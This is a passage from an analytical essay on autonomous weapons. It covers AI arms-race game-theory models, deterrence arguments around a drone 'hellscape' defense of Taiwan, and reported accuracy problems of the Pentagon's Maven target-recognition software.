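The rival is making the same calculation, so the chance that it fields first depends on what it expects the other side to do. Suppose two identical states each have a weapon that works 60 percent of the time, and both use the first version of the rule. If each is sure that the other will wait, the bar is 80 percent and both wait. If each is sure that the other will field, the bar drops to 20 percent and both field, even though only their expectations have changed. Each then expects to lose 10, although both would have lost nothing by waiting.

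This is a version of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scharre (2021) explains the dilemma in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and adds a point from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may discourage an attack. It becomes a problem if the rival responds in a way that leaves both states worse off. In the First World War, Germany turned to chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

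AI may make the security dilemma worse. According to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper by scholars at Georgetown and the University of Iowa, the dilemma is more severe when attackers seem to have the advantage over defenders and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A rival cannot judge a drone's autonomy from a photograph, because it depends on the software. Estimates of another country's AI soon go out of date, and weapons that operate at machine speed can make striking first seem safer. The paper warns that states may respond by fielding weapons without rigorous testing.

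It recommends that governments stop claiming decisive advantages and explain publicly how they test their weapons, without revealing technical details. In the example above, believable restraint would keep both states at the safer outcome. But outsiders find it hard to check a promise to test software, for the same reason they find it hard to check the software itself.

### What formal models of races predict

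Researchers have built more elaborate models of rivals who can get ahead by neglecting safety. Most concern very powerful AI or other technologies that could change the balance of power, so their results need some adapting before they apply to drones.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

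Risk rises with enmity. It falls as μ rises, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. These disaster probabilities, from the model's formulas for two teams, show the less obvious effect of what the teams know about each other.

| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
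| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, because being more careful would let its rival overtake it. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful and weak ones take risks, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous in the second row of the table and less dangerous in the third, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

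The effect of extra competitors can also reverse. If enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent when μ is 6. The risk falls in the second case because, with more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

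e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. Cutting corners buys little when luck matters a great deal, so the risk of disaster is usually lower in less decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Their results therefore confirm the earlier warning about openness for highly decisive races and reverse it for the rest.

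They use the missile race of the 1950s to show how bad information can make a country rush. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Under the decision rule, American officials had greatly overestimated the chance that their rival would deploy first.

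Neither model lets a state wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, adds that option. In each period a state can field the most capable version of a technology it can build, field a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is worse for both sides than losing the race. The state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning. It gambles if enmity is high and it is not far behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. A close race can thus be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public.

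The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In one worked example with low enmity, both sides always field their most capable version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they hold back. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each attempt safer but raise the overall risk, because there would be more attempts. The simple decision rule has the same property. If a weapon must work 50 percent of the time to be fielded, one that works 45 percent of the time stays in the laboratory and harms nobody. If engineers raise that to 55 percent, the weapon is fielded and fails 45 percent of the time. Stafford and colleagues find that past a certain point, further improvements do reduce the total risk. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes get a laggard to hold back by sharing other technical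 discoveries, but when the stakes are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### Who pays for a disaster

In all of these models, a disaster hurts everyone, but most weapon failures are more local. A drone that crashes or attacks its own side mainly hurts its owner, which ought to encourage caution. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar two-player game, in which a race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. In every round, the unsafe choice yields a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, but it also raises the chance that the player who chose it loses everything at the end.

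*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the prediction that being behind makes recklessness more tempting. Human players responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. Because no lives were at stake in this laboratory game, it is weak evidence of how often a general would take the same gamble.

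Whether a model predicts a race can depend on whether its payoffs include safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Each state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula subtracts nothing for accidents, so both states reduce safety to the minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) counts safety in the payoffs. In its main case, racing lowers a state's safety level from 1 to 0.85, and a state that loses safely still keeps part of the prize. The paper argues that self-interest could then lead rivals to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

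*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less optimistic. It suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of such an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Falling behind is less final with most autonomous weapons, because an army can copy, jam or shoot down a rival's better drone within months. The models give a stronger reason to expect haste where a lead could decide a war before the other side adapts, as with a system that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. None of the models includes a third party, such as the residents of a town where the drones are used, that suffers from a failure but has no say in the race.

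### Competition without an arms race

Scharre doubts that the military competition over AI is an arms race. He uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year normal, and said that in arms races it exceeds 10 percent and sometimes reaches 20 or 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget.

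That figure does not settle the matter, because it is six years old and measures spending at one moment, while Wallace's test is about growth. Software also costs little to copy, so two countries could race to automate their weapons without either budget changing much. Scharre himself describes a possible competition in speed that resembles an arms race in the biologist's sense, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad."

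Governments that believe they are in a race can also cut testing, whether or not budgets show one. Scharre thinks militaries would manage the risks of new AI more or less adequately if they had no competitors, but may accept more risk to field a system first. He therefore advises officials not to talk about an "AI arms race." In the example of the two identical states, such talk could lead both to field their systems instead of waiting.

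His cases also count against Horowitz's view that militaries insist on weapons that work. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition around the rotors. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The F-35 program took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing the fighter before its first test flight, so even a slow program can rush testing, the stage that matters most for safety.

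Armed forces tolerate many accidental deaths. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the services. These cases weaken the claim that unreliability keeps weapons out of service, but they do not show that competition overrides it. The Osprey's managers feared missing a deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft.

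In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Scharre said that senior American officers strongly believe humans should stay involved, partly because they know AI makes mistakes. He still expects competition to remove people from at least some kinds of decisions, because what works on the battlefield will settle the question. His forecast therefore depends on the machines working, or at least on their speed making up for their errors.

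### Safety thresholds and the cost of waiting

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further than Scharre in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies and their allies are using talk of a race with China to discard safety standards that engineers developed during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, helped found modern risk analysis while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

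Engineers express some of these limits as safety integrity levels. At level 1, a safety system may fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases in which it has to act. At level 4, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system meets such a limit for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies apply the term to vague assurances, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe," without giving a number. They also criticize the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which evaluated generative AI for defense. Its work led to a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" instead of a framework based on established safety practice. This is evidence about how the Pentagon assesses software, but it does not show that a weapon entered service because someone had relaxed a safety limit.

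In a 2026 statement for the AI Now Institute, a research organization, Khlaaf applied the argument to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. She wrote that if language models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because the human who approves the output is likely to trust it too much. She also wrote that such models are often only about 50 percent accurate. That figure means little without knowing the task and the conditions, but her comparison between the two uses does not depend on it.

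Soldiers may die if an army withholds a weapon, whereas an engineer can usually make a reactor safe by shutting it down. Emil Michael's example of a laser that protects a base full of sleeping soldiers relies on this point. Horowitz argues similarly that a weapon that hits its target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old "on their fifth cigarette" is a better weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. They are right that an average error rate can hide the danger of many copies failing together. But a commander also needs to know what will happen without the weapon, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that.

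Suppose drone attacks kill 100 soldiers a year at a base, and an autonomous defense would save 60 of them but kill 10 bystanders by mistake. Delaying it a year for more testing would result in 50 more deaths overall. If the testing halved the number of bystanders killed, it would take ten years to make up for those deaths. If the defense killed 70 bystanders a year instead, the delay would save lives from the start. A government cannot know which case it faces until it has measured the weapon's error rate, so the possible deaths from delay are a reason to test faster, rather than skip testing, and to field the weapon once its error rate is known and tolerable.

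## Deterrence theory: can a weapon that may fail still deter?

A rival's threat is a stronger reason to field a weapon early if the weapon can deter an attack despite sometimes failing. The strongest argument that it can comes from defense against invasion. Invaders have to move troops and supplies in a planned order across open ground or water, and a defender can disrupt that plan without destroying the whole force. A small country can afford tens of thousands of drones. If they can also keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, a would-be invader should expect to fail and decide not to attack. This strategy, called deterrence by denial, does not require any single drone to be reliable.

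### Schmidt's land defense and the Taiwan "Hellscape"

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a bold public claim of this kind in June 2025, when he described how he would build the US military from scratch. High-flying drones would watch everything and immediately send "bomber drones" against an invader. With that defense, he said, "it would be essentially impossible to invade a country by land" (Goldman 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*). Schmidt has a stake in the idea because he founded a company to make autonomous drones (SAN, *Ex-Google CEO wants AI drones in modern warfare, calls tanks ‘useless’*).

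His argument from cost is still strong. In Noema's *AI & Drones*, he says that armies used to choose between firing a lot of inaccurate artillery and a few expensive guided weapons, and that drones now offer both numbers and accuracy. By his figures, a $5,000 drone can destroy a $5 million tank. Even if only one drone in 100 succeeded, the defender would spend $500,000 on drones for each tank destroyed, a tenth of the tank's cost.

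Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, made a more modest claim in 2024. He said that if China began to invade Taiwan, he would send thousands of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft into the Taiwan Strait and turn it into an "unmanned hellscape." The Taipei Times (2024) reports that he wanted to make the invaders miserable for a month, which would give other forces time to arrive. Delaying an invasion is easier than defeating one, so his version can tolerate more failures than Schmidt's.

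In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) turn the idea into a plan for Taiwan to defend itself. They argue that American drones would have to fly from distant bases, so they would be expensive and few, while Taiwan could use cheap short-range ones. Attacks would begin about 80 kilometers from the coast with long-range drones, armed boats and underwater vehicles. Closer in, mines would slow the landing craft so that more drones could strike them, and short-range drones would attack during the last five kilometers and on the beaches. By one estimate, the Chinese navy can land only 19,000 troops in a single trip, compared with 156,115 Allied troops landed on the first day in Normandy. Any landing craft sunk would also leave fewer for the next trip.

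Two parts of this plan use autonomy. In the final stretch, terminal guidance would keep a drone on its target if the radio link failed. In the outer zone, Pettyjohn and Campbell expect jamming too heavy for Taiwan to rely on precise targeting data. *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026), their article on the plan, recommends programming the weapons there to attack any ship in a designated "kill box." Because no person would choose which ship to attack, these weapons would probably count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

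Schmidt would connect his drones through a network that he assumes an enemy cannot jam. If he is wrong, all his bombers would lose their targets at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell avoid that danger by letting the weapon choose its own targets, and they accept that it will make mistakes. Those mistakes would be fairly rare in the kill box, because most ships there during an invasion would be targets. But China plans to carry supplies on requisitioned civilian ships. A weapon that spared every ship that looked civilian would therefore miss part of the fleet, while one that attacked every ship would also sink any neutral ships still in the box.

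### How numbers offset unreliability

Buying more drones can make up for a low success rate. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports that CNAS advised the Pentagon to buy "good enough" long-range drones in large enough numbers to absorb losses. Suppose a defender has 1,000 drones that each succeed 30 percent of the time. The defender can expect 300 hits, and if the drones fail independently, the chance of fewer than 250 is about 1 in 5,000. The defender would need 334 drones that succeed 90 percent of the time to expect the same number of hits, so the less reliable drones are the better purchase if each costs less than a third as much.

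If there is also a 20 percent chance that one shared fault disables every drone, expected hits fall only to 240, but the chance of no defense at all rises from almost nothing to 20 percent. This is the common-mode failure described earlier, and an enemy will try to cause it, perhaps with a new kind of jamming or decoy.

The table also shows the effect of splitting the fleet equally between two programs with independent faults. It assumes the defender needs 200 hits to stop the invasion.

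| Fleet | Expected hits | Chance of no hits | Chance of at least 200 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drones, no shared fault | 300 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 drones, one program | 240 | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 drones, two programs | 240 | 4% | 64% |
| 2,000 drones, one program | 480 | 20% | 80% |
| 2,000 drones, two programs | 480 | 4% | 96% |

Doubling the fleet does not protect against a fault that all the drones share. Splitting the fleet between two programs helps only if half the drones can do the job alone. With 1,000 drones, losing either half leaves about 150 hits, which is too few, so the second program only adds another fault that could defeat the defender.

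A real defense would combine drones with other weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell also include sea mines, artillery and antiship missiles, and a bug in the drones' software would not affect a mine. This is a good reason to treat autonomous weapons as one layer of a defense, and it counts against Schmidt's design, in which everything depends on one network.

### What the attacker believes

These figures describe what would happen in a war. Deterrence depends on what the attacker expects to happen, or, as Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, writes, on "the perception and understanding of the adversary." Suppose conquest is worth G to an attacker and a failed invasion costs it C. If it thinks the defense will collapse with probability b, an invasion is worthwhile when bG > (1 − b)C, or

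b > C / (G + C)

If the attacker's gain from conquest (G) equals its loss from failure (C), it will attack only when its odds of success are better than even, so a 20 percent chance of a shared fault is too low. If it values conquest at five times the loss from failure, it needs odds of only 17 percent, and the same 20 percent chance is enough for it to invade. A flawed swarm can therefore deter a cautious government and still fail to deter one that is determined to conquer.

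The attacker may also misjudge how well a weapon works. A swarm that would fail in combat can deter an attack for decades if the attacker believes it works. But if the attacker thinks an excellent swarm is a bluff, the swarm won't deter it, and the defender then has to fight a war it had hoped to prevent.

Software makes such errors likely, because an army can parade its drones but observers cannot see how well they recognize a ship. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

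A defender could stage a demonstration, but one realistic enough to convince a rival would also help the rival's engineers find countermeasures by showing them how the drones search, how they coordinate and what confuses them. Nuclear tests had this drawback to a lesser degree, because knowing the size of an explosion does little to help anyone stop the bomb. Lonergan notes that secrecy makes AI especially hard to display as a threat. As a partial remedy, Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that Taiwan publish an unclassified version of its drone doctrine. That would show resolve, but it would not prove that the software works.

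OECD's *US Admiral Paparo’s AI 'Hellscape' Plan to Deter Chinese Invasion* (2024) reports that Chinese military experts called Paparo's plan intimidation and doubted that the United States could deploy such systems in time. This is limited evidence of how China has responded, because the source is a short AI-generated summary and experts in China have reason to belittle an American threat in public whatever they think of it. Still, their reported doubt was about whether the weapons would be deployed in time rather than whether they would work reliably.

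Taiwan has given them grounds for that doubt. It makes about 10,000 drones a year and aims to make 180,000 in 2028. NDTV reports a further target of 100,000 a month by 2030, about half of them for export, and a plan for the armed forces to acquire more than 210,000. The American version also depends on weapons that industry has yet to produce in quantity, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*. Wes Hutto, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks Taiwan's officers will not give up enough of their jets and warships to pay for a hellscape and that its divided public will not accept living in an armed camp. He calls the plan operationally brilliant but politically unrealistic, and concludes that only a clear American commitment can deter China. His objections have little to do with whether drones work, but they matter just as much for deterrence,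 because drones will not deter a rival that expects Taiwan never to buy them.

### Flaws that stay hidden until the war

A defender may not know about the flaw either. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls a warning from the 1980s about the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to build an automated shield against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the panel that advised on its software. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys "on the day of battle." Armed forces usually make software dependable by repairing it in the field. The Navy, for example, had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

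An invasion would take longer, so Taiwan might be able to correct a fault between waves of ships. It would have less chance to fix weapons in the outer zone, because they have to disrupt the first wave.

The absence of war does not show whether a weapon has such a flaw. Two historians of nuclear strategy, quoted by Fujimoto and Benz, write that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens." Twenty years without an attack could mean that the rival fears the swarm, that it never intended to invade, or that it is waiting for a better moment. None of these shows that the drones would have worked. A defender that takes the peace as proof that they would may neglect its mines and missiles, which would make the flaw more damaging if war came.

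A rival may also discover a flaw that the defender has missed. If spies or hackers can learn whether the swarm has the shared fault, the attacker no longer has to gamble on a 20 percent chance. Even an attacker that dreads failure will attack if the fault is present and hold back if it is absent. It can also keep looking, since each software update may introduce a new fault. A hidden flaw is therefore safest for the defender when neither side can find it, but a military can't plan for that.

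### How autonomous weapons could make war more likely

Even a swarm that works may make peace less stable. Horowitz examined this risk in *When Speed Kills* (2019), which draws on security studies and military history. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* lists his concerns as arms races, instability in a crisis and escalation once fighting has begun. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he points out that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A government that fears losing before it has time to think may authorize local commanders in advance to fire, or plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, and both policies make a mistake harder to stop. Schmidt, despite his enthusiasm, shares part of this worry, and NTI reports his warning that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk."

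Speed also affects a less obvious part of deterrence. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of the theory, held that a threat must come with an assurance that the rival will not suffer if it complies. Lonergan argues that autonomy can undermine this assurance, because a rival may doubt that anyone can call the machines back. Let p be the chance that the weapons strike a rival that attacks, a the chance that they strike it by mistake when it holds back, and C the cost of being struck. The rival's incentive to hold back is

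(p − a)C

A one-percentage-point rise in the rate of mistaken attacks weakens deterrence as much as the same rise in the rate of misses. Making a weapon quicker to fire can therefore weaken deterrence even if it reduces misses, because mistaken attacks may rise by more than misses fall.

How much this matters depends on whether the weapons are on patrol or in storage before a war. If an armed patrol has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of attacking someone by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is about 97 percent. Drones kept in a warehouse until a person launches them, after an invasion has begun, carry almost none of this risk. The objection is therefore serious for autonomous boats that patrol a disputed sea, but much weaker for Hellscape, unless a government launches the drones on a false report of an invasion.

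A mistaken attack could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens without anyone deciding to widen it. Suppose a patrol boat mistakes a rival's turn for an attack run and fires, and the rival's boats fire back automatically. Both sides have losses to avenge before either government hears of it. The government whose boat fired first would want to say that it was an accident, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that this is hard to convey when the cause lies in software. The other side cannot easily tell a bug from an order or a hack, and a government could order an attack and blame the machine. He suggests that rivals share information about autonomous systems under an incidents agreement modeled on one that the United States and the Soviet Union made for their navies.

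Uncrewed weapons may also make it easier to start a fight, because a leader who sends only machines doesn't risk the lives of their own troops. But they can also help to end one, because shooting down a drone kills nobody, and the government that lost it can let the matter drop more easily than if a pilot had died. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

### Threats that leave something to chance

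Schelling also had an idea that seems to support using unreliable weapons as deterrents. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he discussed a problem with nuclear threats. A government that would destroy itself by retaliating can hardly persuade anyone that it would choose to. But it can create a risk that the conflict will escalate whatever it chooses, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. A swarm that its owner cannot fully control looks like an example.

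An unreliable weapon is a poor deterrent because the risk of war it creates has to be about the right size. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by seizing an island, the defender would lose 20, and each would lose 100 in a war that got out of hand. A risk of such a war above 10 percent is enough to deter the rival, but above 20 percent the defender would rather give up the island. The threat is therefore useful only if the risk is between 10 and 20 percent, and a government that fields a poorly tested weapon does not know what risk it has created. It could be 2 percent, which the rival would ignore, or 40 percent, in which case the defender would have done better to give up the island.

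The risk must also depend on what the rival does. In Schelling's scheme, the danger grows as the rival advances and shrinks when it backs down. A drone that attacks at random is equally dangerous either way, so it gives the rival no reason to hold back and some reason to destroy the drones first. This kind of threat also works by punishment. A defense meant to stop an invasion works by blocking it, so a drone that fails to find its ship adds no deterrence.

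### Secure states, insecure states and the cycle of trust

Horowitz argues in a 2026 article that a government's willingness to take such risks with nuclear weapons depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of this ability has little to gain from AI that might be faster but less reliable, while one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept the danger. The United States, which has a secure arsenal, declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to nuclear use. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation more tempting. Russia has discussed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and the Soviet Union earlier tried to guarantee retaliation with its Perimeter system.

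This fits the earlier decision rule, in which unreliability holds back governments that feel safe, while fear can lead others to deploy anyway. But one country's weapons affect how safe another feels. If a country had drones that could follow mobile missile launchers, its rival might become less sure of its own second strike, and so more willing to automate. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon, because a launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater vehicles would have trouble tracking submarines in real time.

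The type of government may also matter. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests that they might accept more risk from machines to depend on fewer people. But he expects leaders of all kinds to want control over whether a war escalates, which is a reason not to hand that decision to software.

He also describes a cycle of trust in a new technology. At first people trust it more than it deserves, and automation bias makes them less likely to look for its errors. Accidents and disappointment then produce a "trust gap," in which they trust it too little even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. His example of the trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War. Its generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles already existed, and this preference probably hurt the army.

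Making a technology safer can at first increase the danger, as in the race model by Stafford and colleagues. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. He adds that slightly too little trust can be useful where an error would be disastrous, as in detecting a missile attack. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer correctly distrusted his computer when it gave a false alarm.

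Deterrence depends as much on the rival's trust in the weapon as on the owner's, and the two may differ. If both overrate a swarm, it deters well until someone tests it. The worst combination is an owner who overrates the swarm and a rival who underrates it, because the owner will refuse to compromise while the rival expects an easy victory. A publicized accident could cause this if the owner dismissed it as a fault already fixed and the rival took it as proof that the whole swarm was worthless.

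Horowitz presents the cycle as a simplified model and admits that some technologies, such as DVD players, never followed it. He also says there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Altmann and Sauer complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that the subject had received little systematic attention. Researchers have given it much more attention in the nine years since, but still have very few events to study.

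### Which weapons the deterrence argument supports

A weapon's ability to deter by reputation lowers the bar for fielding it less than one might expect. In the earlier example of a rival with an even chance of fielding first, the bar was 62 percent if only a working weapon removed the threat, and 50 percent if fielding the weapon removed it whether or not it worked. If a weapon that would fail in war still has an even chance of deterring the rival, the bar is about 57 percent.

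The argument does support fielding weapons that often miss. Cheap drones that hit a ship once in three attempts can make an invasion look hopeless if there are thousands of them, their failures are mostly independent, mines and missiles back them up, and a person launches them only after the invasion has begun. Waiting for a drone that hits nine times in ten could leave the defender with only a prototype when an invasion begins. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has said he expects his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027.

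The deterrence argument does not support fielding weapons that attack the wrong things in peacetime, or relying on one program that nobody has tested against serious jamming. Mistaken attacks weaken a rival's reason to hold back, and if the program fails, the whole defense fails at once. Buying more copies solves neither problem. In these cases, the argument supports developing reliable weapons and continuing to use alternatives in the meantime.

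Cheap drones also make it harder to justify skipping tests. A claim of 99 percent reliability would need the support of 299 trials without a failure, which would cost about $1.5 million at $5,000 per drone. A drone that succeeds against ships 30 percent of the time could never pass that test, but its makers could use the same test to check a narrower claim, such as that the drone stays inside its kill box. They would do best to run the trials where a rival could not watch.

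The argument is less useful to the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Hellscape relies on what Pettyjohn and Campbell call simple guidance, and they describe the technology as neither exotic nor overly complex. A drone does not need a large language model to stay locked on a ship or recognize the edge of a kill box. A government could accept the whole case for deterring an invasion with drones and still agree with Amodei that models like Claude are not ready to choose targets.

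## Technical tests of machines and their operators

A drone that attacks any ship inside a kill box has an easier task than one that must tell a destroyer from a freighter, or a working tank from a wreck. Some of the best-known evidence on the harder task comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. The accuracy figures for Maven describe its target-recognition software, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that uses it. An officer at a screen can check the software's results against other intelligence, but a drone that has lost its radio link has only its own sensors.

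### Recognizing targets in new surroundings

Maven's newest reported results are for ships. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told The Wire China that a large effort began in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels and train software on them. The Maven team recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could recognize a Chinese destroyer. But Manson had also learned of many problems and said accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be." On a drone boat with a single camera, a little ocean spray can disrupt tracking. She gave no percentage for ships, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the software would mistake a freighter for a warship. Such mistakes would matter a great deal in the Taiwan Strait, where an invasion fleet would include civilian ships.

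According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* (2024), a summary of a Bloomberg report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The summary doesn't give the number of objects or separate missed targets from false alarms. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how the corps used the software in a 2020 exercise. The program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

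An army might reasonably use software that finds a smaller share of targets than its analysts do. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a region, and analysts find 84 percent of the vehicles in the images they check but have time for only a quarter of the images. They find 210 vehicles. Software that finds 60 percent but scans every image finds 600, and the analysts can spend their time checking its suggestions. Maven's developers made a similar argument, Manson said. They also found it hard to say whether their software was better or worse than people, because they had no baseline for human performance. The argument doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks whatever it finds, because nobody checks its targets first.

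The 60 percent figure also depends on where the tests took place. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts. When the military used the software in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the software could not recognize tanks, or any objects in snow. It also could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so it could not help judge whether a strike had succeeded. By Manson's account, detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent. They began to recover after the team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and its contractors retrained the software on them.

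*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that by May 2022, about three months after Russia's invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps had resolved its early technical difficulties and was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. Retraining may account for only part of that time, but Taiwan could not spend even a few weeks retraining its outermost drones after an invasion began.

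Officials and journalists made these numbers public, and the Pentagon presumably has better ones. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The public record may be skewed in either direction, because officials have reason to publicize successes and reporters have reason to look for failures.

### High confidence in wrong answers

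A less obvious danger is that a program can be highly confident even when it is usually wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of a US Air Force trial in which this happened. An experimental recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," but its own confidence was 90 percent.

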